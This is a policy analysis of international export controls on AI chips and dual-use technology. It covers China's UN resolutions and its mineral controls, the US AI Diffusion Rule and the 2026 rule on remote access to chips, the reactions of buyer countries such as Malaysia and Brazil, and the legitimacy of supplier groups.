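| Restrictions on what developing countries need | None | None that are "undue" |
| Complaint | Undue restrictions persist | Undue restrictions are increasing, in particular "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Next step | A report (2021), then more dialogue (2022) | More dialogue, perhaps leading to guiding principles |

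In an April 2026 backgrounder, SIPRI calls the 2024 text more moderate than the earlier ones because the only concrete step it suggests is guiding principles. Two years before that text, China's messaging had left open the possibility of alternatives to the supplier groups. The 2024 wording on the groups is also softer, because a group mandated to admit only states with sound export controls can call itself inclusive in line with that mandate.

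The 2024 text, however, is harsher about controls like the American ones. It objects to coercive measures that violate international law and to attempts to impose them through the groups. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, held a separate vote on the paragraph containing these objections and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions.

China submitted the resolution again in 2026. According to *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, the new text calls for a stronger United Nations role and asks states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations. The committee approved it at the end of October, and the full Assembly did so on 4 December, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who linked the resolution to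 the rapid development of AI and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. He said that building a "technological iron curtain" was unpopular and that the resolution had again passed with a high number of votes, but he gave no figures.

### Who voted for them

The UN General Assembly adopted the 2021 resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Abstentions don't count towards the result, so the resolution passed with the votes of 40 percent of the membership. The United States voted against the draft in committee. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, so at least 40 of them did not vote for a resolution that took up the movement's long-standing complaint.

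The sponsors are also a narrower group than the complaint suggests. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27, and the UN General Assembly's record of the 2024 draft lists 28. Neither list includes Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran or South Africa. Iran's absence is surprising, given how long it has opposed the Australia Group. These governments may dislike the controls but not want to align themselves with China, or they may hope to get more from the suppliers by negotiating separately.

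Some group members also supported the resolution. Four of the 27 sponsors in 2021 belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group: China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia also belongs to two of the other groups. Kazakhstan was no longer a sponsor in 2024 but still voted in favour.

A separate vote on AI split states in a similar way. On 25 November 2026, another Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the United Nations' role in discussions of non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. The draft did not concern export controls, so the result does not show how those 79 states would vote on chip controls. But it suggests that the Assembly would already be divided over who should make rules for AI if a supplier group were formed.

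### The argument and the replies

China argues first that states affected by a rule should help to make it. The resolutions say that proliferation concerns "are best addressed through multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". Supplier states can reply that their groups do not bind buyers, because each member limits only its own exports and no state has a general duty to sell.

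That reply is convincing if the buyer can go elsewhere. It is much weaker for ASML's EUV machines, because the buyer has no other supplier and a refusal has the same effect as a prohibition. It fails for a rule that extends jurisdiction to goods made abroad, since the rule restricts what a Taiwanese or Dutch company may sell from its own factory even though the company's government had no vote on it.

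Suppliers have a better reply: universal negotiation would include the governments whose weapons programmes the controls are meant to stop. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, one determined member has been enough to keep chipmaking technology off the list. But this justifies excluding outside states only from discussions of technical thresholds and intelligence, not from those about the general conditions of supply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's conferences endorsed full-scope safeguards in the 1990s without having to agree on technical specifications for equipment.

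China also argues that access to technology is a right. The resolutions cite the three treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the disputes over Article IV and Article XI are about how far those treaties support this claim. The resolutions go further than the treaties. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives rights to the treaty's parties, but the resolutions extend them to "all States", including Pakistan, which was a sponsor in both 2021 and 2024 and never joined the treaty.

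None of these treaties gives anyone a right to buy AI chips. For chips, the resolutions have to rely on a broader statement, added in 2022, that all countries are "entitled to benefit from science and technology". A supplier government could accept that statement and still deny that it obliges a particular company to sell a particular machine. Outside states would have a much stronger claim to chips if they had given something up in return, as they did when they renounced nuclear weapons.

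The last step in the argument is that present controls go beyond non-proliferation, and there is good evidence for this. SIPRI notes that the United States openly uses export controls to sustain its "strategic technology leadership", and that the EU counts them among the tools of its economic security strategy. The Dutch minister's 2023 letter also named technological leadership as an aim. Suppliers answer that advanced chips have serious military uses. The same rule can have both motives, but a refused buyer cannot tell which one decided its case, so it has little reason to accept the refusal as fair.

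Most of this evidence, however, concerns national controls, while part of the resolutions' complaint is about the supplier groups. The four groups' lists name no target country, and the United States restricted China's chipmaking without going through the groups. China can point out that several of the newer parallel controls began as Wassenaar proposals, but that does not show that the groups imposed them. The argument therefore counts against extraterritorial rules and controls meant to preserve a commercial lead, but it does not establish that supplier groups should admit every state.

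### China inside and outside the groups

China's conduct fits poorly with the demand it made in 2021 and 2022. It actively helps revise the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists and opposes India's admission, but a group "open to participation by all States" would have admitted India and Pakistan years ago.

China does not reject export controls in principle either. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) accepts that necessary controls serve non-proliferation. China's position can be read as a consistent objection to controls that serve one country's strategy, or as that of a state that values the group where it has a veto and attacks the ones that kept it out. The timing slightly favours the second reading, since China brought its first resolution in 2021, after its applications had stalled and American restrictions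 on its technology companies had begun. But this isn't conclusive, because a government may notice a real injustice only when it becomes the victim.

China's difficulties make it a less convincing advocate, but they do not answer the argument itself, which Egypt or Indonesia could make without the same difficulties. China's own export controls have made it even less convincing.

### The system China built after 2020

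Western governments regarded China as a source of sensitive technology for weapons programmes until the early 2000s. China then tightened its export rules and brought them closer to those of the supplier groups. The Export Control Law of 2020 put the separate rules for dual-use, military and nuclear items under one framework. Regulations in 2024 added detailed rules for dual-use items and made the Chinese control lists more like Wassenaar's. The Ministry of Commerce issues most of the licences.

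The system also has parts that come from American practice and have no equivalent in the four groups. SIPRI describes three lists of foreign companies:

- The export control list names companies that China considers a danger to its security or that have broken its rules, and restricts supplies of dual-use items to them.
- The watch list names companies that have not cooperated with Chinese checks on how they use what they buy. SIPRI compares it to the American Unverified List.
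- The Unreliable Entity List, created in 2020, can bar a company from trade with China altogether. It serves more openly as an answer to foreign pressure.

Chinese law also applies abroad. A foreign company that re-exports a controlled Chinese item, or sells a product containing one, may need the Chinese government's permission. Only the United States had claimed this power before, and China had strongly criticised it for doing so.

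This system affects AI mainly in two ways. Since 2020, a separate Chinese catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI software, such as algorithms that recommend content to individual users. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, whose recommendations depend on such an algorithm. The system also covers minerals used in chips and other hardware.

### Minerals and foreign-made goods

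In 2023 China began adding critical minerals to its export controls. It later added rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. It also controls some of the technology for processing them. The supplier groups list some of these materials too, but their controls depend on specifications such as purity. China's controls go beyond those specifications and cover materials that other governments do not usually treat as dual-use.

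Most of the measures require exporters to get a licence and name no country. The main exceptions are bans aimed at the United States and Japan. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States, and of all dual-use items to American military users. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, it banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users.

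The furthest-reaching rules came in October 2025, at the height of the trade dispute with Washington. They required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if controlled Chinese rare-earth materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials were to decide case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. China was thus claiming authority over other countries' products, much as the United States did, in the same supply chain that the United States was trying to control.

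Within weeks Presidents Trump and Xi reached an agreement, and China suspended the October rules for a year. It also paused its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, but kept the ban on supplying the American military. The older licence requirements stayed in force, and at the end of 2025 China began to issue general licences that cover repeated shipments of rare earths. Some European companies received them, though SIPRI mentions reports that officials applied the controls selectively.

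China kept preparing for further disputes after the agreement. In April 2026 it adopted a regulation on supply-chain security that allows export controls as a countermeasure against foreign companies. According to People's Daily Online, other regulations issued on 7 April let China take countermeasures when a foreign law reaches unlawfully into other countries and harms China's sovereignty, security or development. China applies its own export law abroad too, so the use of these regulations depends largely on which foreign laws China judges to be unlawful.

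That November the United States issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Guo called it economic coercion and said it went against "the common understandings between the two countries". China threatened to respond, but was evidently still appealing to its agreements with the United States.

### Security or retaliation

China's Ministry of Commerce says the mineral controls are meant to keep Chinese materials out of weapons that could threaten China. It says the restrictions on Japan aim to curb "remilitarization" and the possession of nuclear weapons. The first claim deserves to be taken seriously, because China has much the same reason to refuse materials to American arms makers as the United States has to refuse chips for Chinese military supercomputers. China's bans on exports to military users fit this explanation fairly well.

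Other measures are harder to explain in this way. SIPRI, which receives support from the Australian defence department for its work on the subject, concludes that China has used its controls in ways that are "retaliatory and coercive". Much of its evidence is about timing. China put more than 50 companies on the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, the year of Trump's tariffs, up from four in 2024. In April 2026 it added seven European entities to its export control list over arms sales to Taiwan, one day after the EU announced sanctions that affected Chinese companies.

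Timing alone could mislead, because security threats and trade disputes often arise together. The suspension of the October rules is stronger evidence, because China set them aside as part of a trade settlement and so evidently thought it could do without them for a while. The rules may still have had some security purpose, but their value in bargaining seems to have mattered more.

China's export controls burdened companies in third countries. In a 2025 survey that SIPRI cites, European importers complained of long waits and unclear procedures. Some applicants had to explain how they would use the materials and supply photographs of their production lines. Officials need some of this information to check an end user, but it could also help a Chinese competitor. Buyers of American technology have had similar worries about licensing.

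SIPRI finds that several states, not only China, now use export controls coercively, and that this makes the controls harder to sustain as a form of cooperation against the spread of weapons. It advises asking China to explain how it would balance access to technology, non-proliferation and unilateral controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group would be a natural place to ask, since China already has to justify its positions to other suppliers there.

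### When the target is also a supplier

Iraq and Libya could do little to retaliate against the countries that refused them chemicals, but China has what SIPRI calls de facto monopolies in critical materials such as gallium, which it can withhold in response. A supplier group that restricts exports to China therefore has to account for retaliation.

In the furnace example, two governments each valued denial at 12 and a sale at 10, so each needed only assurance that the other would refuse. Suppose the buyer now retaliates against any government that refuses, which lowers that government's payoff by 3.

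| | B refuses | B allows the sale |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets −3, B gets 10 |
| A allows the sale | A gets 10, B gets −3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If A refuses, B now gets 10 by selling and only 9 by refusing. Both therefore sell, even if each is assured that the other will refuse, although both would still be better off if both refused. Any loss from retaliation greater than 2 would have been enough to cause this, even if it was smaller than the whole benefit of denial.

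A group can survive retaliation against one member more easily than retaliation against all, provided its members share the loss. If the buyer punishes only B, a joint refusal leaves A with 12 and B with 9. A can then pay B 1.5, leaving each with 10.5, and neither gains by selling. But if the buyer punishes both, each has 9, and no payment between them can bring both above 10. They would instead have to reduce the harm from retaliation by building stockpiles or finding other sources of the minerals.

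Those remedies take time, but they also limit how far China can use its controls. Whenever China restricts a mineral, its customers have more reason to open mines and refineries elsewhere, just as chip restrictions give China a reason to develop its own chipmaking machines. China may therefore gain more from threatening to cut off supplies than from doing so, which would help explain why most of its controls are licence requirements that officials can tighten or relax.

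The two systems can conflict directly for companies caught between them. Suppose the United States passes the MATCH Act and ASML stops servicing a Chinese factory to comply. China could respond to the law with countermeasures under its April regulations, and delay licences for rare-earth parts that ASML's suppliers need. The Dutch government would then have to protect ASML from both a partner, the United States, and a customer, China. A supplier group that asked the Netherlands to stop such servicing would have to offer it some help in dealing with China's response.

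## How chip suppliers treat buyer countries

Malaysia has attracted nearly 100 billion dollars of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and many of those data centres need chips that American companies design. Malaysia is not a target of the American chip controls, and it has no AI chips of its own to sell. Many other countries are in a similar position, and the suppliers have to decide how many chips to sell them and on what conditions.

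American officials worry that chips sold to some buyer countries could end up serving China. An importer might secretly send the chips on to a Chinese company, or keep them and rent out their computing power, so that engineers in Shanghai train a model on machines in Malaysia. Renting is harder to control because the chips never enter China.

The United States has written two sets of general rules for buyer countries, one in January 2025 and one in November 2026. It wrote both alone, without a supplier group.

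### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. Most sales to all other countries could go ahead, but the biggest clusters of chips needed extra scrutiny or were forbidden.

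The US officials who wrote the rule expected the most powerful AI systems to need enormous numbers of chips. They wanted to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries without disrupting ordinary trade, so they set limits by quantity. They measured quantity in multiples of the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

- A company in a middle-group country could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
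- Each middle-group country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States.
- Big cloud companies could go beyond the national limits if they met strict security and reporting standards. They could then put up to 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25 percent in the whole group. American companies also had to keep most of their chips at home.

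An approved American cloud company that owned a million chips could have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's entire national quota of 50,000. An Indian competitor without that approval had to share the quota with every other Indian buyer. The quota was generous for most countries, since most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips, but Carnegie expected India to use it up quickly.

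The licence-free allowance was easier to abuse. Purchases under it did not count towards the national quota, so someone who set up thirty shell companies could have bought 51,000 chips in a year without any official reviewing the orders. Carnegie recommended cutting the allowance to about 300 chips and doubling it each year for the next three years as chips improved.

The rule also put model weights on the American control list for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies could not store these weights in embargoed countries, and could transfer them only to firms with headquarters in the favoured group, under strict cybersecurity standards. An American company could therefore run its best model in its own Malaysian data centre if the data centre met those standards, but it could not give the weights to a Malaysian company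 without a licence.

This kind of control is useful only while closed models are better than open ones. Once a developer anywhere publishes weights of similar quality, a buyer has little reason to ask for the controlled ones.

### Why the middle group objected

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the main foreign suppliers, were all in the favoured group. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were not, although the first three are American allies or close partners and none of the four was known for smuggling. India and Israel complained. The rule also split the European Union, whose members trade freely with each other.

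Governments in the middle group could also object that the rule did not explain how a country could move to the favoured one. An agreement with Washington could double a country's quota, but even a country that policed its importers well had no guarantee of promotion. Carnegie thought the United States should at least make clear that promotion was possible, partly so that the policy would not look like a plan to shut out the Global South permanently.

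Unlike buyers of nuclear technology, a middle-group country had no treaty to appeal to, so it had to lobby Washington. Lobbying worked in this case, where American chip and cloud companies also disliked the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

After the announcement, companies could not tell for a long time which parts of the old rule still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Carnegie had predicted that controls on a few smuggling hotspots would move the smuggling elsewhere. The United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. If officials acted there, Carnegie expected it to move again,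 perhaps to India or Latin America.

### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

The United States issued a narrower rule eighteen months after dropping the old one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it in mid-November and stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. (An executive order made "super intelligence" the official American term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen one of the bureau's rules written outside the bureau, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The bureau's licensing officials will still have to apply the new rule.

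The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. American law already required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China. The new rule extends this requirement to chips sent to data centres owned by others that rent a "significant" amount of computing power to such a company. It applies in every country, and also covers customers from Macau and all embargoed countries. Officials will decide licence applications case by case.

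"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is enough computing power for research and small commercial projects but far too little to train a leading model.

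Suppose a Japanese data centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. This comes to about 7.9 million units, so the operator needs no licence. If the company then asks for 300 more, the total would rise to 12.6 million and the operator would need an American licence, even though no chip has moved and the operator bought them legally years ago. Splitting the order between Tokyo and Osaka would not help if the two sites share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

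The Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten operators with no links to each other. It could use them for ten separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions, but it could hardly train one large model on them, because training requires chips that exchange data constantly. The rule therefore restricts training much more than everyday use.

An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but it must also check its customers, including their indirect owners. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

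The control exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and videos, because officials judged that these did not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption leaves much ordinary business unrestricted, but it also gives operators a reason to describe a customer's work as recommendation, and outsiders cannot easily see what a rented chip is computing.

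### Licences for five countries

The other main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever rents them. The bureau describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement also covers chips made outside the United States with American technology, so a Brazilian buyer cannot avoid it by ordering an Nvidia chip directly from Taiwan.

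Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries do not need a licence, provided the exporter files monthly reports. If Google and a Malaysian company both build data centres in Johor, Google can import chips without a licence, while the Malaysian company must wait for an official to decide whether to grant one.

There is a security argument for this difference, since American officials can question and punish an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries, and even a local firm with a perfect record gets no similar exemption. A government in the region could reasonably suspect that the rule also has a commercial purpose.

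The rule makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to a licence requirement to have their chips made abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is meant for AI data centres unless there is evidence that it is not, and the rule removes some of the ways these designers could provide that evidence. A foreign factory might therefore be reluctant to take an order from a young Malaysian chip company.

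The bureau will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may blacklist the companies involved as well. Import restrictions are unusual here because they could penalise businesses unrelated to the chip trade, such as furniture makers.

Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

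| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that need permission | All but the favoured group, above a licence-free amount | Five named countries, besides those already under controls |
| Limit on quantity | National quotas and limits on the largest clusters | No national quotas; a threshold for renting to Chinese companies |
| American cloud companies | May exceed quotas if approved, within limits on where they build | Exempt in the five countries if exporters report |
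| Closed model weights | Controlled above a training threshold | Control removed |
| Enforcement | None | Since 19 November 2026 |

Most of the old middle group is better off under the new rule. Poland, India and Switzerland no longer face a quota. But the five named countries have lost the licence-free allowance for their own companies and cannot know in advance how many chips they will get.

### How the five countries and China responded

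Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November to comply with the US rule on AI chips. He also asked Washington to clarify the rule and said his ministry would notify 117 approved data centre projects once it officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

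Two weeks later he explained that compliance was difficult because Malaysia lacks proper records of who buys advanced chips, and that he had asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). His complaint is fair, because Washington may punish Malaysia for tolerating evasion while American exporters and officials hold the best information about the buyers. Denial notifications warn members of a supplier group about suspicious buyers, but Malaysia has to ask for such information as a favour.

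Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a requirement that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. He said Malaysia would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had already told President Trump this at a summit in Manila. The bureau's summary of the rule does not include this export requirement, so he was probably referring to wider trade talks. He defended the concession by saying that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor industry.

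By 6 December he was calling the matter "quite worrying" because it could affect tens of thousands of workers. He had begun working on a joint approach with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to adopt a common position (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)). Four of the five named countries belong to the association, so together they could bargain over a much larger market than any has alone.

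Brazil reacted more cautiously, and President Lula's government began to assess the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule might delay a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres the government encourages through a scheme called Redata (Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*).

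The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason why Brazil is on the list, and suggests the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém. If that is right, a single project has put all of the country's buyers under a licence requirement. Without a stated reason, Brazil cannot know what it must change to get off the list.

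China threatened to respond to the rule on behalf of its own companies, which lose access to rented chips. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in those companies' normal trade with companies in other countries (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). If China retaliated, Malaysia and its neighbours could come under pressure from both sides, much as the Dutch have over chipmaking equipment.

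### The AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The United States also encourages buyers to choose American technology through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government supports the packages it selects, for example with loans and guarantees. The companies must still obey export controls, so a package for Indonesia may receive American financing and also need an American licence.

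A country that buys a package gets a working system without having to assemble it from many suppliers. It also becomes more dependent on its suppliers, because replacing one part of a package is harder than changing the supplier of a single chip. The US government finds packages attractive largely because they create this dependence.

Pax Silica is a diplomatic initiative on the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026), an article in an Irish socialist newspaper that opposes the initiative. The declaration is a political commitment rather than a treaty. In it, the signatories pledged to cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, to invest together, and to protect sensitive technology from countries they distrust.

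The United States announced new projects to expand the Pax Silica consortium in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In November, the consortium's original seven members plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

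Pax Silica is informal, like the supplier groups, but it isn't one yet. Its members have not agreed on a control list, and the declarations don't require Japan, for example, to consult the United States before approving a sale that the United States has refused. Its membership also doesn't suit a supplier group. The ten members don't include the Netherlands, home to ASML, or Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, and several of them matter mainly as buyers, investors or sources of minerals.

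The working groups could change that by drafting common rules for checking end users. Pax Silica would then begin to do some of a supplier group's work with buyers taking part, which none of the four older groups has managed. Including buyers would make the rules easier to defend but could also weaken them, because the Gulf states want as many chips as they can get.

### Tiers, bilateral deals and declarations

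Singapore's experience shows that signing a declaration guarantees a country little. Singapore was an original signatory of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Within days, it was on the American list of countries with a high risk of diversion, and its companies needed licences for advanced chips. American officials may have had good reasons, since they suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. But the other signatories have now seen that membership did not protect Singapore from these restrictions, or even get its firms the same treatment as American firms.

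A bilateral deal can promise a buyer a set quantity of chips in return for specified security measures, and both governments can adjust it to local conditions. Carnegie objects that the United States does not have enough officials to negotiate dozens of such deals and process thousands of licences. The Biden administration took months to help arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government.

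Deals also favour buyers with something to offer. The Emirates have money to invest, and India has a huge market, but a small country with neither may wait years for a reply. American negotiators can ask for things that have nothing to do with AI, such as lower tariffs or soybean purchases. A buyer that makes such concessions to get chips is likely to see the security conditions as one more item in a trade negotiation.

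Under a tier system, a government knows which group it is in and how many chips its companies may buy, and countries in the same group get the same terms. For this reason, Carnegie preferred to repair the AI Diffusion Rule instead of replacing it with deals, by admitting more countries to the favoured group and giving the others a clearer way to move up. The November rule repeats the Diffusion Rule's main fault on a smaller scale, because it puts countries in a worse group without publishing what they must do to leave it.

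Carnegie is probably right about tiers, provided the conditions for moving up are public and any country that meets them can count on promotion. Deals could still help countries meet the conditions, and a forum like Pax Silica could give buyers a say in setting them. But the system would be of little use to buyers if Washington could rewrite the tiers by itself. It dropped the first set after four months, and then put five countries under a new requirement three days after announcing it.

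Buyers can respond to that uncertainty by looking for another supplier. Carnegie warned that countries without reliable access to American chips would have a reason to support Chinese chipmaking. Chinese chips are still scarcer than American ones, so few buyers can switch completely today. But a data centre lasts for many years, so a government planning one now has to guess who will still be willing to sell it chips in 2035.

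## What won and lost the acceptance of outside states

Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the American chip rule of November 2026, but within three weeks its prime minister was seeking a common position on the rule with neighbouring countries. Kazakhstan declared in 2015 that it would follow the Australia Group's guidelines, though no law required it to. Both governments comply, but Malaysia would probably stop sooner if it found another supplier. The older groups have existed long enough to give some evidence of what makes outside states accept a rule rather than merely tolerate it.

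### A standard for judging the groups

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it has that right. Acceptance by outside states is the sociological kind, and a group can have one kind without the other. A group that sold reactors to anyone who paid would be popular with buyers but indefensible. Chemical suppliers, on the other hand, would have been right to refuse Iraq whatever Iraq thought of them.

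Buchanan and Keohane propose three tests for the normative question of whether an institution deserves support. It must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. Its conduct must also match its stated procedures and goals, which they call integrity. They weigh the tests together, so an institution that fails one may still deserve support. They reject the view that states' consent is enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and a weak state may have no real choice about joining.

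The Nuclear Suppliers Group does well on rights and benefits, because refusing to sell a reactor violates nobody's basic rights and no other body is ready to take over the group's work on dual-use items. It does worse on integrity. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s enforced its lending terms less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. The 2008 exemption for India is open to the same criticism, though the suppliers did change their rule openly.

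Buchanan and Keohane also ask to whom an institution answers. They note that the World Bank has long been accountable, but to its biggest donors. Supplier groups likewise answer mainly to their own members. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, outsiders need enough information to judge an institution and some way to dispute its terms, and an institution that persistently withholds that information is presumed illegitimate. Supplier groups have good reason to keep individual refusals secret, because a refusal notice may expose an intelligence source. But without at least summary figures for each group, outside states cannot check the members' claim that they rarely hinder peaceful trade.

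The standard fits the American rules on foreign-made goods better than it fits a supplier group, which claims no authority over outsiders.

Outside states also differ in what they want. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that an institution's legitimacy depends partly on which communities have to accept its authority. A country that makes chemical precursors may want a vote on the control list, while one that only buys them may care more about delays and refusals.

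### Six conditions for acceptance

The Australia Group is the best evidence that a supplier group benefits from an existing treaty against the danger it addresses. Two conventions ban the weapons that the group tries to prevent, and many outside states copy its lists. But Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention also gave the group's critics their best argument. A treaty does not seem to be indispensable, since the Missile Technology Control Regime had more adherents than the Australia Group in early 2025 without a comparable treaty banning missiles. That comparison may overstate the missile regime's relative appeal, because every EU state already belongs to the Australia Group and has no need to adhere to it.

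Outside states can adopt a rule more easily when it targets a harm rather than a named rival. COCOM existed to restrict the Soviet bloc, so a neutral country could hardly have treated its list as a general standard. Brockmann describes the aims of the later groups as more inclusive and notes that a growing number of outside states follow their guidelines voluntarily. The main case against relying on neutral wording is the Dutch and Japanese equipment rules of 2023, which named no country. China protested anyway, because it had good reason to think it was the target. Iran rejects the Australia Group's controls for a similar reason, although they name no country either. Neutral wording probably persuades bystanders more than it persuades a state that expects to be refused exports.

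Published rules are the nearest thing to a requirement for winning outside states' acceptance, because those states cannot copy a secret list. Singapore and the Philippines could adopt the Australia Group's lists without joining it. The group also publishes the factors its members consider before adding an item, which Brockmann says gives outsiders some idea of what to expect and a basis for comment. Its confidential meetings have reduced its acceptance, and it has had to counter its image as a secretive cartel.

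The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest evidence that publishing rules is not enough to win outside states' acceptance. It set out every quota, and India and Israel still objected to its terms. A government can also publish a decision without justifying it, as the United States did when it announced that Brazil posed a high risk of diversion. Buchanan and Keohane would require public reasons for a controversial decision and a chance for critics to respond.

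India's entry into the Australia Group supports the case for admitting states by stated criteria. According to Brockmann, members check applicants against all the published criteria "without exception or exemptions". India met the criteria despite its earlier scepticism about supplier groups. But admissions have been rare since 2007, and meeting the criteria does not guarantee admission, because members may consider other matters and any member can object. An applicant must also make, export or tranship listed items, so a country that only buys them cannot join.

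Some researchers want stricter admission. *Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?* argues that many members of the nuclear and missile groups have nothing relevant to export, and that membership should be limited to active exporters because consensus is already hard to reach. The Arms Control Association complains that the groups grew after the Cold War by loosening their original criteria. Stricter admission would probably make it easier for the groups to reach decisions, but it would permanently exclude states that only buy.

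Easier admission has not satisfied the critics either. The Hague Code of Conduct, a set of political commitments on ballistic missiles, is less demanding than the missile regime so that more states will join. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) finds that the code shares the regime's "birth defect", because critics still see it as a tool of the haves against the have-nots. If so, buyers may object more to the unequal distribution of the technology than to the admission rules.

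The case for consistent treatment rests mostly on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India. The exemption weakened the group's answer to its critics and let Pakistan demand the same terms, but it probably did less harm to compliance. Its effect on behaviour is hard to find. The group went on admitting members for several years, and India now follows the guidelines because of the exemption.

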